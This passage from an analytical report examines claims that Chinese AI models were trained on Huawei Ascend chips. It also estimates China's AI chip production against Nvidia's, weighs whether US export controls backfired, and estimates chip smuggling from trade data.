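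Huawei sells these chips, and outsiders have not checked its account of how it trained the models. In a dispute in July 2025, an entity calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that a different Huawei model, Pangu Pro, had copied elements of Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this and said it had developed and trained the model independently, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). If a developer did start from another company's parameters, some of the pre-training would have happened on that company's chips, and even a truthful statement by the developer about its own hardware would be misleading.

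### Did Z.ai train GLM-5 on Huawei chips?

In January 2026, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said it had fully trained GLM-Image, an image generator, on Huawei's Ascend servers using MindSpore, Huawei's software for building AI models, The Edge Singapore reported. This is Z.ai's one clear claim about training, but GLM-Image is not a large language model, and the claim does not cover the company's flagship model.

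GLM-5, released a month later, has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so doing it entirely on Ascend chips would have been a notable achievement. Reuters reported that Z.ai had developed the model using Chinese chips "for inference". A later post on the Hugging Face website, *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model* (2026), said Reuters had reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore, but added that Z.ai had not confirmed this. The post's author may have confused GLM-5 with GLM-Image.

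The section on Chinese chips in Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), is about running the finished model rather than training it. The engineers adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip families and compressed its parameters so the whole model would fit on a single Huawei machine. Elsewhere they mention trying code for Nvidia's CUDA platform during reinforcement learning, which rapidly made the model worse. This suggests they did at least some post-training work on Nvidia chips.

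Z.ai has reportedly claimed that it trained the GLM-5 family on Huawei chips alone. The technical report for the original GLM-5 doesn't support this claim for that model and gives some reason to doubt it. The claim could still be true of a later version, such as GLM-5.2.

### DeepSeek's cautious move to Ascend

In August 2025, the press reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run for its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, the reported causes were unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

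DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips were used for some of the training, but Huawei's statement did not specify which stage. The newsletter Tech Buzz China and the analyst Ryan Cunningham examined the question in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026). They relied mainly on a leaked transcript of a July meeting at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

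Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4 Flash, the smaller version of the model. They put demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The chips could plausibly serve those customers and also handle much of the post-training, but the transcript does not show that they did V4's pre-training. *The Month China Closed the AI Stack* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) gives some evidence that they did not. It reports that in May 2026 a DeepSeek product manager told investors the company used domestic chips for training only in "selected small experimental settings".

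In June a different group, made up of Huawei and three research institutes in Shenzhen, said it had post-trained V4-Pro, the larger version, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. It said it had updated every parameter rather than adding a small trainable layer. This is harder than generating answers, because the chips must hold and synchronise changes to 1.6 trillion parameters. But DeepSeek had already pre-trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens. Tom's Hardware notes that the group published no test results, duration or efficiency figures, and that DeepSeek did not comment.

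DeepSeek may soon attempt training, which is harder than inference, on Huawei's Ascend chips. In November 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report, based on several industry sources, that the company would use Ascend to train its next model. On 1 December, DeepSeek published its software for serving models on Ascend, according to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend chips* (2026). That software is for inference, so it does not confirm the training plan.

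### LongCat-2.0

Meituan, best known for food delivery, makes the strongest claim. It announced at the end of June 2026 that it had trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese chips.

It had been working towards this for three years. According to Tech Buzz China, its engineers began adapting their training software in July 2023 and met the chip vendor every week. When they first started up a cluster of 10,000 chips, the scheduling program failed before training began, because the job's memory requirement was a larger number than the program could store. In bigger clusters, random bit flips in memory were a routine problem. To trace such errors, engineers need code that gives exactly repeatable results, but one piece of such code at first ran 20 to 70 times slower than the ordinary version. The team completed its first full training run around the Lunar New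 Year of 2024.

LongCat-2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The compute needed was therefore about:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the model had used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token, the estimate would be about 33 times larger. The rule is approximate because it omits some of the computation, such as relating each token to earlier ones and deciding which experts to use.

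To turn this into time, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume a utilization of 30%, which they take from Huawei's experience with Pangu Ultra MoE. They also assume that the cluster made progress for only 40% to 75% of the time and lost the rest to failures, restarts and delays. Their central estimate is about 1.7 million chip-days. One set of inputs that gives this result is a peak speed of 380 trillion operations a second, within the range usually quoted for Huawei's Ascend 910B, and progress 60% of the time:

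1.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ (380 trillion × 30% × 60% × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 1.7 million chip-days

That is about 33 days on 50,000 chips. With the other inputs unchanged, the run would take about 27 days if the cluster made progress 75% of the time and about 50 days if it made progress 40% of the time.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | About 48 billion | Meituan |
| Training text | More than 35 trillion tokens | Meituan |
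| FLOP per active parameter per token | 6 | Rule of thumb |
| Number of chips | About 50,000 | Sources disagree on whether Meituan gave it |
| Type of chip | Ascend 910B or similar | Inferred from Meituan's remarks about memory |
| Utilization | 30% | Assumed, from Pangu Ultra MoE |
| Share of time spent making progress | 40% to 75% | Assumed |

Meituan has not said how long the run took, so the 33 days is an estimate of what such a cluster could do. It may be too low, judging by Huawei's figures for Pangu Ultra MoE. About 6,000 Ascend chips processed 1.46 million tokens a second for that model, or about 243 per chip. LongCat-2.0 has more active parameters, so each chip would process roughly 198 tokens a second. At that speed, 50,000 chips would need 41 days without interruptions, or about 68 days if they made progress 60% of the time. The two estimates probably differ because Huawei's utilization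 figure counts work that the six-FLOP rule leaves out. LongCat-2.0 was designed to do less of that work, so the true figure could lie between them.

Meituan may have written hours where it meant days when it reported its own total. In the model card for *LongCat-2.0*, it writes that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-hours", but 1.7 million chip-days is about 41 million chip-hours. Finishing in under 10 million would require each chip to do at least 280 trillion useful operations a second, about five times the speed implied by Huawei's figures for Pangu Ultra MoE.

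Nobody outside the project has confirmed which chips it used either. The model card mentions only "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of closely linked AI chips. xyzlabs reports in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that Meituan's official material specifies neither the chip model nor the total number of chips, and that the popular figure of 50,000 Ascend 910Cs comes from Chinese media and guesswork. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham attribute the 50,000 figure to Meituan but rule out the 910C. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, and a 910C has 128 gigabytes.

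Both sides may be partly right. A 910C consists of two processors in one package, each with 64 gigabytes of memory, and Meituan may have counted each processor as a separate chip. Meituan's superpods also hold up to 48 machines, which at eight chips per machine makes 384, the number of 910Cs in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. If Meituan did count processors, 50,000 of them would make only 25,000 complete 910Cs, and the estimate of the running time would hardly change.

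Despite these gaps, the claim is credible. Meituan used almost the same amount of compute as Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra over a year earlier, on a cluster several times larger. Meituan also says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model during training, which would be impressive on so many chips. LongCat-2.0 adds evidence that a customer of Huawei could also train at this scale, and with a mixture-of-experts model, which is harder to train efficiently.

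Other companies have made smaller or vaguer claims since. According to Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026), China Telecom used Huawei's MindSpore and 8,192 Ascend 910Cs to train Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model released in November 2026. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026) adds that researchers redesigned the model to suit the 910C. The model uses only about 17 billion parameters per token, so even with as much training text as LongCat-2.0, it would have needed about a third of LongCat-2.0's compute. Tech Buzz China mentions reports that Baidu trained a key version of its ERNIE 5.1 model on chips from its own subsidiary, Kunlunxin. If so, companies can train models on Chinese chips other than Huawei's.

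In these reports, "Chinese chips" means chips designed in China. Some Ascends contain processors made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung, so a model trained entirely on Ascends may still have depended on foreign factories. How many such chips China can make by itself is a separate question.

### Why Nvidia's advantage is larger in training

Liang's figure of 16,000 Huawei chips for 4,000 Nvidia ones implies a ratio of four to one. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked it by comparing Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, with Huawei's recent Ascend chips. They found that the ratio depends heavily on the job:

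| What is compared | Ascend chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed (Ascend 950DT) | About 2 |
| Arithmetic at the same number format (Ascend 950DT) | About 5 |
| Inference | 3 to 5 |
| Large-scale training (Ascend 910C or 950DT) | 8 to 10 |

Memory speed often limits inference, so much of the GB300's extra arithmetic power goes unused in that work, and its smaller advantage in memory matters more. For the 950DT, the analysts' model puts the ratio at only 2.9 to 3.3.

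Measured speeds give a somewhat wider gap. In one public test, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. The analysts estimate that 16,000 Ascend chips running the larger V4-Pro could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, or about 190 to 300 million per chip. One GB300 would then equal 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends. But the test used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia, so the true ratio is probably lower, and Liang's four to one is reasonable for inference.

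In training, the chips process many tokens together, so they can reuse each parameter they fetch and spend more of their time on arithmetic. The GB300 has an advantage of about five to one in arithmetic speed. The rest of the gap comes from how well the chips work together. A developer that needs five times as many chips has more links to manage and more parts that can fail, and one slow machine can hold up thousands of others. When a chip fails, the cluster may have to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

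Small differences of this kind multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an Nvidia cluster has a utilization of 40% and makes progress 90% of the time, while an Ascend cluster manages 30% and 70%. Nvidia's advantage would then be:

5 × (40 ÷ 30) × (90 ÷ 70) ≈ 8.6

By the analysts' ratio for training, DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips would be equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s, about half the number Liang's figure suggests.

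The number format can matter too. DeepSeek trains in an 8-bit format called FP8, which takes half the memory of 16-bit numbers. The Ascend 910C does not support FP8 directly, so DeepSeek has had to convert its models to another 8-bit format to run them on that chip. The newer 950 series does support FP8.

Electricity is less of a handicap than the number of chips suggests, at least for inference. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300. The 910C uses about three times as much as the 950DT, so the cost of running Chinese models depends partly on how quickly companies can replace older chips.

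### What a leading model would take

LongCat-2.0 is a good model but not a leading one. Independent tests place it near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, although it did much better on one coding test. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham therefore also considered a stronger model, Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so the analysts assumed 35 trillion tokens, the same as for LongCat-2.0, and estimated that training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The six-FLOP rule alone gives 2.2 × 10²⁵. If Moonshot used twice as much text, both figures would double.

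On these assumptions, 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could do the pre-training in about 49 days. The estimate ranges from 33 to 146 days because nobody knows how reliably such a cluster would work. About 27,000 chips would need 90 days, and about 81,000 would need 30. In theory, 50,000 GB300s could finish in about five days. The 950DT was due to become available only in late 2026, so this is a forecast of what Chinese developers could do with it.

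Developers also need compute before the final run, to test designs and mixtures of training text on smaller models, and after it, for post-training. According to the analysts, the final run may take a fifth or less of the programme's compute. If it takes exactly a fifth, a K3-scale programme would need about 12 million chip-days, or about eight months on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs. The GB300 cluster would need less than a month, leaving the rest of the year for other experiments. The gap between the two clusters would be smaller for the parts of the programme that resemble inference, but still large.

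Different parts of this work can run on different clusters. Chips from Cambricon, Kunlunxin and other Chinese makers use different software and links, so developers have rarely, if ever, combined them with Ascends in one large training run. But the other chips can handle experiments, post-training and inference, which frees the Ascends for pre-training. The analysts conclude that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the Ascend 950 class, available for much of a year, could support a K3-scale programme mostly on Chinese hardware, probably with a model designed around Huawei's limitations.

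So the evidence supports the part of the first premise about Chinese chips: Chinese companies can pre-train large models on them, at around 10²⁵ FLOP. It doesn't show that training is as cheap or fast as on Nvidia chips, or that the resulting models are as good. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham judge that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, which suggests that neither company yet regards the Ascend as an equal substitute. Compute also remains scarce. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese company MiniMax, gave its new model, M4, 50 out of 100 and said the main constraint had been limited computing power. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Ascend chips, V5 will be a better test than LongCat-2.0 of whether a leading model can be trained on Chinese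 chips.

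## How many AI chips China can make

A Chinese company can train a large model in a month or two with about 50,000 Huawei chips. A whole industry needs far more chips, because many companies run experiments at the same time and then serve their models to users. After Z.ai released GLM 4.7 in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it cut new sign-ups for its coding service to 20% of their earlier daily level, according to an Asia Society commentary. Chinese data centres are also small by American standards. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's research collection *AI chips*.

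To produce an AI chip, China needs a foundry to make the processor, a memory maker to supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant to join the two. The controls affect each differently.

### Processors

A foundry uses light to print circuits on a round silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The most advanced machines, which the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling to China, use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC has to use older machines that print with 193-nanometre light. These can't print the finest lines in one exposure, so SMIC splits the pattern into parts and exposes the wafer several times. Each extra exposure takes time, must line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones, and is another chance to ruin the die.

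SMIC has still reached what the industry calls the 7-nanometre class. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. On comparable 5-nanometre processes, SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, is reportedly about a third of TSMC's, and the Asia Society commentary cites an estimate that its costs are 40% to 50% higher than TSMC's. An Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, compared with three for a similar chip at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

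Low yields are a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In Epoch AI's example, a foundry that gets 70% working dies for a 137 mm² phone chip would get only 12% for an 800 mm² AI chip. This probably explains why Huawei is moving to smaller dies, even though the new chip is less powerful. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect rate in Epoch's example, the yield would rise from about 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, so a wafer would produce over three times as many working dies.

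The equipment controls have limited the quality of SMIC's processors more than the number of wafers it can process. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) points out that one of the older ASML machines still on sale to China can make 7-nanometre chips. Japan and the Netherlands often copied new American equipment rules about six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese firms time to stock up. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

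### Memory and packaging

HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory because the manufacturer must stack eight or more thin dies and connect them vertically. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is still learning to do this. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work and 70% of its stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%.

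CXMT also has a commercial reason to expand HBM production slowly. Ordinary memory currently earns higher margins, and a wafer holds more than three times as much of it as of HBM. At the end of 2025, CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, and the prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028, partly because they expect the government to insist on more HBM production.

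Controls on the machines for making HBM have had less effect than the December 2024 ban on HBM itself. In 2025, Patel and colleagues found that CXMT could make do with older, slower bonding machines and could still buy advanced equipment from Japan to make the vertical connections.

Packaging is the least restricted step. China has large, experienced packaging firms, and Epoch AI finds that most of the machines for bonding dies together are not under export control. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each generation up to the Ascend 970 in 2028. But SMIC's next process will add only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the gain must come from putting more silicon in each package. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies on top of each other in its AI chips from 2030. Nvidia expects to do this in 2028, with much denser dies.

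Whether processors or memory limit Chinese output depends partly on how well SMIC's factories work. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire lists the factors that determine how many chips a foundry's wafers can supply:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × processor yield × share of wafers used for AI × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm². At 60,000 wafers a month, SMIC could supply about 5.7 million Ascend 950s a year under assumptions that McGuire calls generous (yields of 30% and 75%, and half of the wafers). Under his pessimistic assumptions (yields of 10% and 50%, and a quarter of the wafers), it could supply only about 630,000. Memory is clearly the bottleneck in the generous case, and Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues also see it as the bottleneck. In the pessimistic case, SMIC could be the tighter limit. Liang and Li (2026) consider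 SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*).

### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

Early production of Huawei's Ascend chips depended heavily on stockpiled foreign parts. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, despite the controls. Chinese buyers also stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 7 million of which Samsung shipped in the month between the HBM ban's announcement and its enforcement. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of them.

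Patel and colleagues put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. At two dies per 910C and one per older 910B, these chips needed roughly 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. The TSMC dies could have supplied all of them, even if Huawei lost a fifth in packaging. SMIC probably made many of the dies used, but no outsider has published a reliable split between the two suppliers, so the output of those years is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make alone. Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026.

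### Estimates for 2025 to 2027

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by working out how much memory it can get from each source and which chips that memory fits. For 2026 it arrives at 1.5 million chips:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory instead of HBM
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use stockpiled and smuggled HBM
- 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, of which 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 80,000 use smuggled HBM

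The smuggling figures are the weakest part. Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls them highly speculative.

To compare this output with Nvidia's, Epoch AI converts it into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Both versions of the 950 do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against 1,979 trillion for the H100, so each counts as about 0.505 of an H100. A 910C counts as about 0.79. Huawei's output in 2026 is therefore:

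(750,000 × 0.505) + (320,000 × 0.505) + (430,000 × 0.79) ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips, with less than 4% as much computing power in total.

Even this conversion probably overstates Huawei's output, according to Epoch AI, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and gets less work out of each chip. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output in 2028 would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's measured by memory bandwidth, against about 1% by processing speed. But half of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 are 950PRs, which have less than half the H100's memory bandwidth. Huawei designed them for reading users' prompts, a part of inference that needs less bandwidth than writing the answers. The programme to match Moonshot's Kimi K3, described in the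 previous section, would need 50,000 to 100,000 of the better 950DTs for much of a year. Huawei's 2026 output of 950DTs would be enough for three to six such programmes, with none left to serve users.

Reports that count dies can also make chip output look larger than it is. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives Huawei's 2026 target as up to 1.6 million dies, including some already in stock. At two dies per chip, that is up to 800,000 chips.

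Other estimators use different methods. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* takes the high end of public production estimates as its median case, doubles it for an aggressive case, and multiplies each by the chip performance on Huawei's roadmap. It also cites the US Commerce Department's much lower figure of 200,000 Chinese AI chips in 2025. The market research firm IDC put Huawei's 2025 shipments at 812,000 chips and those of all Chinese firms at 1.65 million, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts 2.12 million chips from all Chinese firms in 2026, up 136% from 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, well below IDC's figure, probably because DIGITIMES leaves out weaker chips that IDC includes.

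In the table, "H100e" means H100-equivalents. The H100e figures for McGuire and for Patel and colleagues are their chip counts converted at the rates above.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, all memory sources (Epoch AI) | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips; 880,000 H100e | Not estimated |
| Huawei, Chinese HBM only (Epoch AI) | Not estimated | 240,000 chips; about 120,000 H100e | About 1% of Nvidia's computing power |
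| Huawei, median case (McGuire) | 400,000 chips; 320,000 H100e | 1 million chips; 650,000 H100e | 2 million chips; 1 million H100e |
| Huawei, aggressive case (McGuire) | 800,000 chips; 630,000 H100e | 2 million chips; 1.3 million H100e | 4 million chips; 2 million H100e |
| Huawei (Patel and colleagues) | 805,000 chips; about 580,000 H100e | 250,000 to 300,000 chips, from Chinese HBM | Not estimated |
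| All Chinese firms, high-end chips (DIGITIMES) | About 900,000 chips | 2.12 million chips | Not estimated |

### Is Huawei falling further behind?

McGuire argued in December 2025 that Nvidia's lead over Huawei was growing. From the two companies' roadmaps, he calculated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Even in his aggressive case for Huawei, its computing output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He also noted that Huawei's Ascend 950 would be weaker than its 910C, which he took as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling.

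Huawei has since done better than his median case. Its 2025 output matched his aggressive case, and Epoch AI's estimate of its 2026 chip output is halfway between the median and aggressive cases. Patel and colleagues had expected production to fall in 2026 once the foreign HBM ran out. They considered slower memory unsuitable for large-scale inference, but Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory.

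Huawei now plans to release its next-generation Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than it had announced, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the chip is twice as fast as the 950, as planned, it will roughly match the H200's processing speed. But Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

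Other Chinese firms are growing too. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, up from the 116,000 that IDC counted in 2025. By McGuire's figures, 500,000 of its Siyuan 590 chips would equal only about 125,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware notes that Cambricon depends on the same SMIC factories as Huawei and also needs scarce HBM, so some of its growth may reduce Huawei's output.

CXMT's expansion could matter more. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates, Nvidia's lead in computing output would shrink from about 200 times in 2026 to 100 times in 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would fall from 73 times to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times:

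2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei would then make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, and Nvidia would make nearly a hundred million. Even with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese-made HBM, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Huawei would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei can grow quickly and still fall behind, because Nvidia is growing from a much larger base and improving its chips faster. Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's matters most for widening the American lead, but its absolute output, which is rising, matters more if the goal is to stop China from training a particular model or equipping its military.

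### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Critics say the controls backfired by pushing China to build the industry they were meant to hold back. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* makes this case in detail. The Chinese government has put an estimated $150 billion into chips since 2014 and wanted Chinese firms to meet 70% of domestic demand by 2025, but they reached only about 30%. CSIS says a major obstacle was Chinese customers' preference for better foreign products. Once the controls made the supply of those products unreliable, customers began to buy Chinese ones. Chinese chip toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 10% to 15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply half of China's AI chips in 2026.

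The Asia Society commentary replies, as FDD does, that China already wanted self-reliance, and adds that the controls only forced its firms to use worse products. But the controls may still have helped Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers that government money had not. A rising market share doesn't show that they did, because a firm's share can grow without it making more chips. If Huawei sells one million chips in China while Nvidia's sales there fall from three million to one million, Huawei's share rises from a quarter to half. CSIS also says the toolmakers' gains probably came mostly from equipment for older kinds of chips.

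The backfire claim conflates demand for Chinese chips with the ability to make them. Controls on American AI chips and the Chinese government's pressure on companies to buy Chinese both raise demand. Controls on chipmaking machines and HBM reduce China's ability to meet it. Both effects are visible at SMIC. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that it was raising prices. When a factory is nearly full, more demand mostly raises prices. The profits can pay for expansion, but SMIC has to wait more than 24 months for some machines, according to *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026).

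Huawei's history suggests that its main problem was manufacturing rather than a lack of customers or design skill. In 2019 it designed a chip that McGuire calls the most powerful AI chip in the world on paper, and TSMC made it. American controls cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. McGuire says Huawei then made no AI chips until 2024, and that the 2024 chip was substantially worse relative to its competitors.

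If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, letting Nvidia sell more in China would not reduce Huawei's output much in the short run. It might reduce investment in Chinese chips later, though industry observers quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times say the switch to Chinese chips is now irreversible whether the United States tightens or loosens its controls (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

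The backfire claim is more convincing for chipmaking machines over the long run. Without foreign competitors, Chinese toolmakers gain customers and experience, which could eventually increase the number of chips China can make. Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of equipment, some of it to copy, and its toolmaking affiliate SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion, according to Patel and colleagues. CSIS cites reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has used former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines to build a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. Tom's Hardware reports that the investment researcher Citrini expects the Chinese company SMEE to begin volume production of a less advanced type of machine, similar to those SMIC now imports, in late 2026 or early 2027.

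Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines in use before 2030. Until then, the equipment controls probably reduce China's output of AI chips, because SMIC could otherwise have bought ASML's best machines years ago. After that, the effect depends on how good the Chinese machines are, and on whether China would have built them without the controls.

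## Smuggling and renting American chips

Chinese firms also use American chips that US rules bar them from buying. Some smuggle them into China. Some buy them through subsidiaries in other countries, which has required a licence since 2023, although for a year exporters could argue that the requirement no longer applied. Others rent them from data centres abroad, which was largely legal until November 2026.

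Together these chips probably make up a large part of Chinese firms' computing power. Rhodium Group's estimate that strict controls would double the compute gap in 2027 also suggests this, because with American compute unchanged, the gap could double only if Chinese firms lost half of theirs. The estimate comes from a model and doesn't separate smuggling from rental or licensed sales.

### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

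*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because Grunewald and Fist relied largely on public reports of smuggling and had to guess how much went unreported.

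SemiAnalysis's figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips is much larger, though it isn't limited to one year. Counting each chip's share of the server, network and cooling, an H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts and a Blackwell chip roughly 2. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers all of that equipment, it corresponds to about 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 Blackwell chips. The H100s would have less total computing power than the Blackwell chips, but still more than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

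| Estimate | Period | Amount | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | 140,000 (median) |
| SemiAnalysis, all its data | Not given | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 750,000 to 1.1 million |
| SemiAnalysis, public trade statistics only | 2026 | At least $11 billion | 220,000 |

Most of SemiAnalysis's evidence is private, but Nanos and colleagues published the part that comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records server exports by the country they are shipped to, while China records server imports by the country where they were made. If a Taiwanese factory ships a server to Malaysia and a trader there sends it on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. A gap between the two sets of figures can therefore reveal goods that reached China through a third country. According to Nanos and colleagues,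 China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China.

Nanos and colleagues call these public sources "infallible", but the inference has several weak points. Sending goods through a third country is often legal, and they acknowledge that trade statistics rarely match anyway. The customs code also covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. And if Taiwan ships very few servers directly to China, even a modest indirect trade can produce a ratio of 75.

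Licensed sales may also account for some of the gap in 2026. An H200 bound for China has to pass through an American laboratory for testing. Taiwan would record it as an export to the United States, but China could record it as an import from Taiwan, creating the same mismatch as a smuggled chip.

Nanos and colleagues use prices to deal with the problem of ordinary servers. For Indonesia and Malaysia, the total value divided by the number of units gives an average of $350,000 to $450,000, and the average shot up in 2026. An ordinary server might cost $15,000, and one with eight recent Nvidia chips might cost $450,000. On those assumptions, an average of $400,000 would mean that the share of AI servers was:

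(400,000 − 15,000) ÷ (450,000 − 15,000) ≈ 89%

AI servers would then account for nearly all of the value, which is good evidence that the trade is mostly in AI hardware. It can't show whether a particular server contained chips that needed a licence, or whether a server that arrived in Malaysia stayed there.

The $11 billion that Nanos and colleagues find in public statistics for 2026 would buy about 27,500 eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, or 220,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, they would use about 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest must come from earlier years or from SemiAnalysis's private data.

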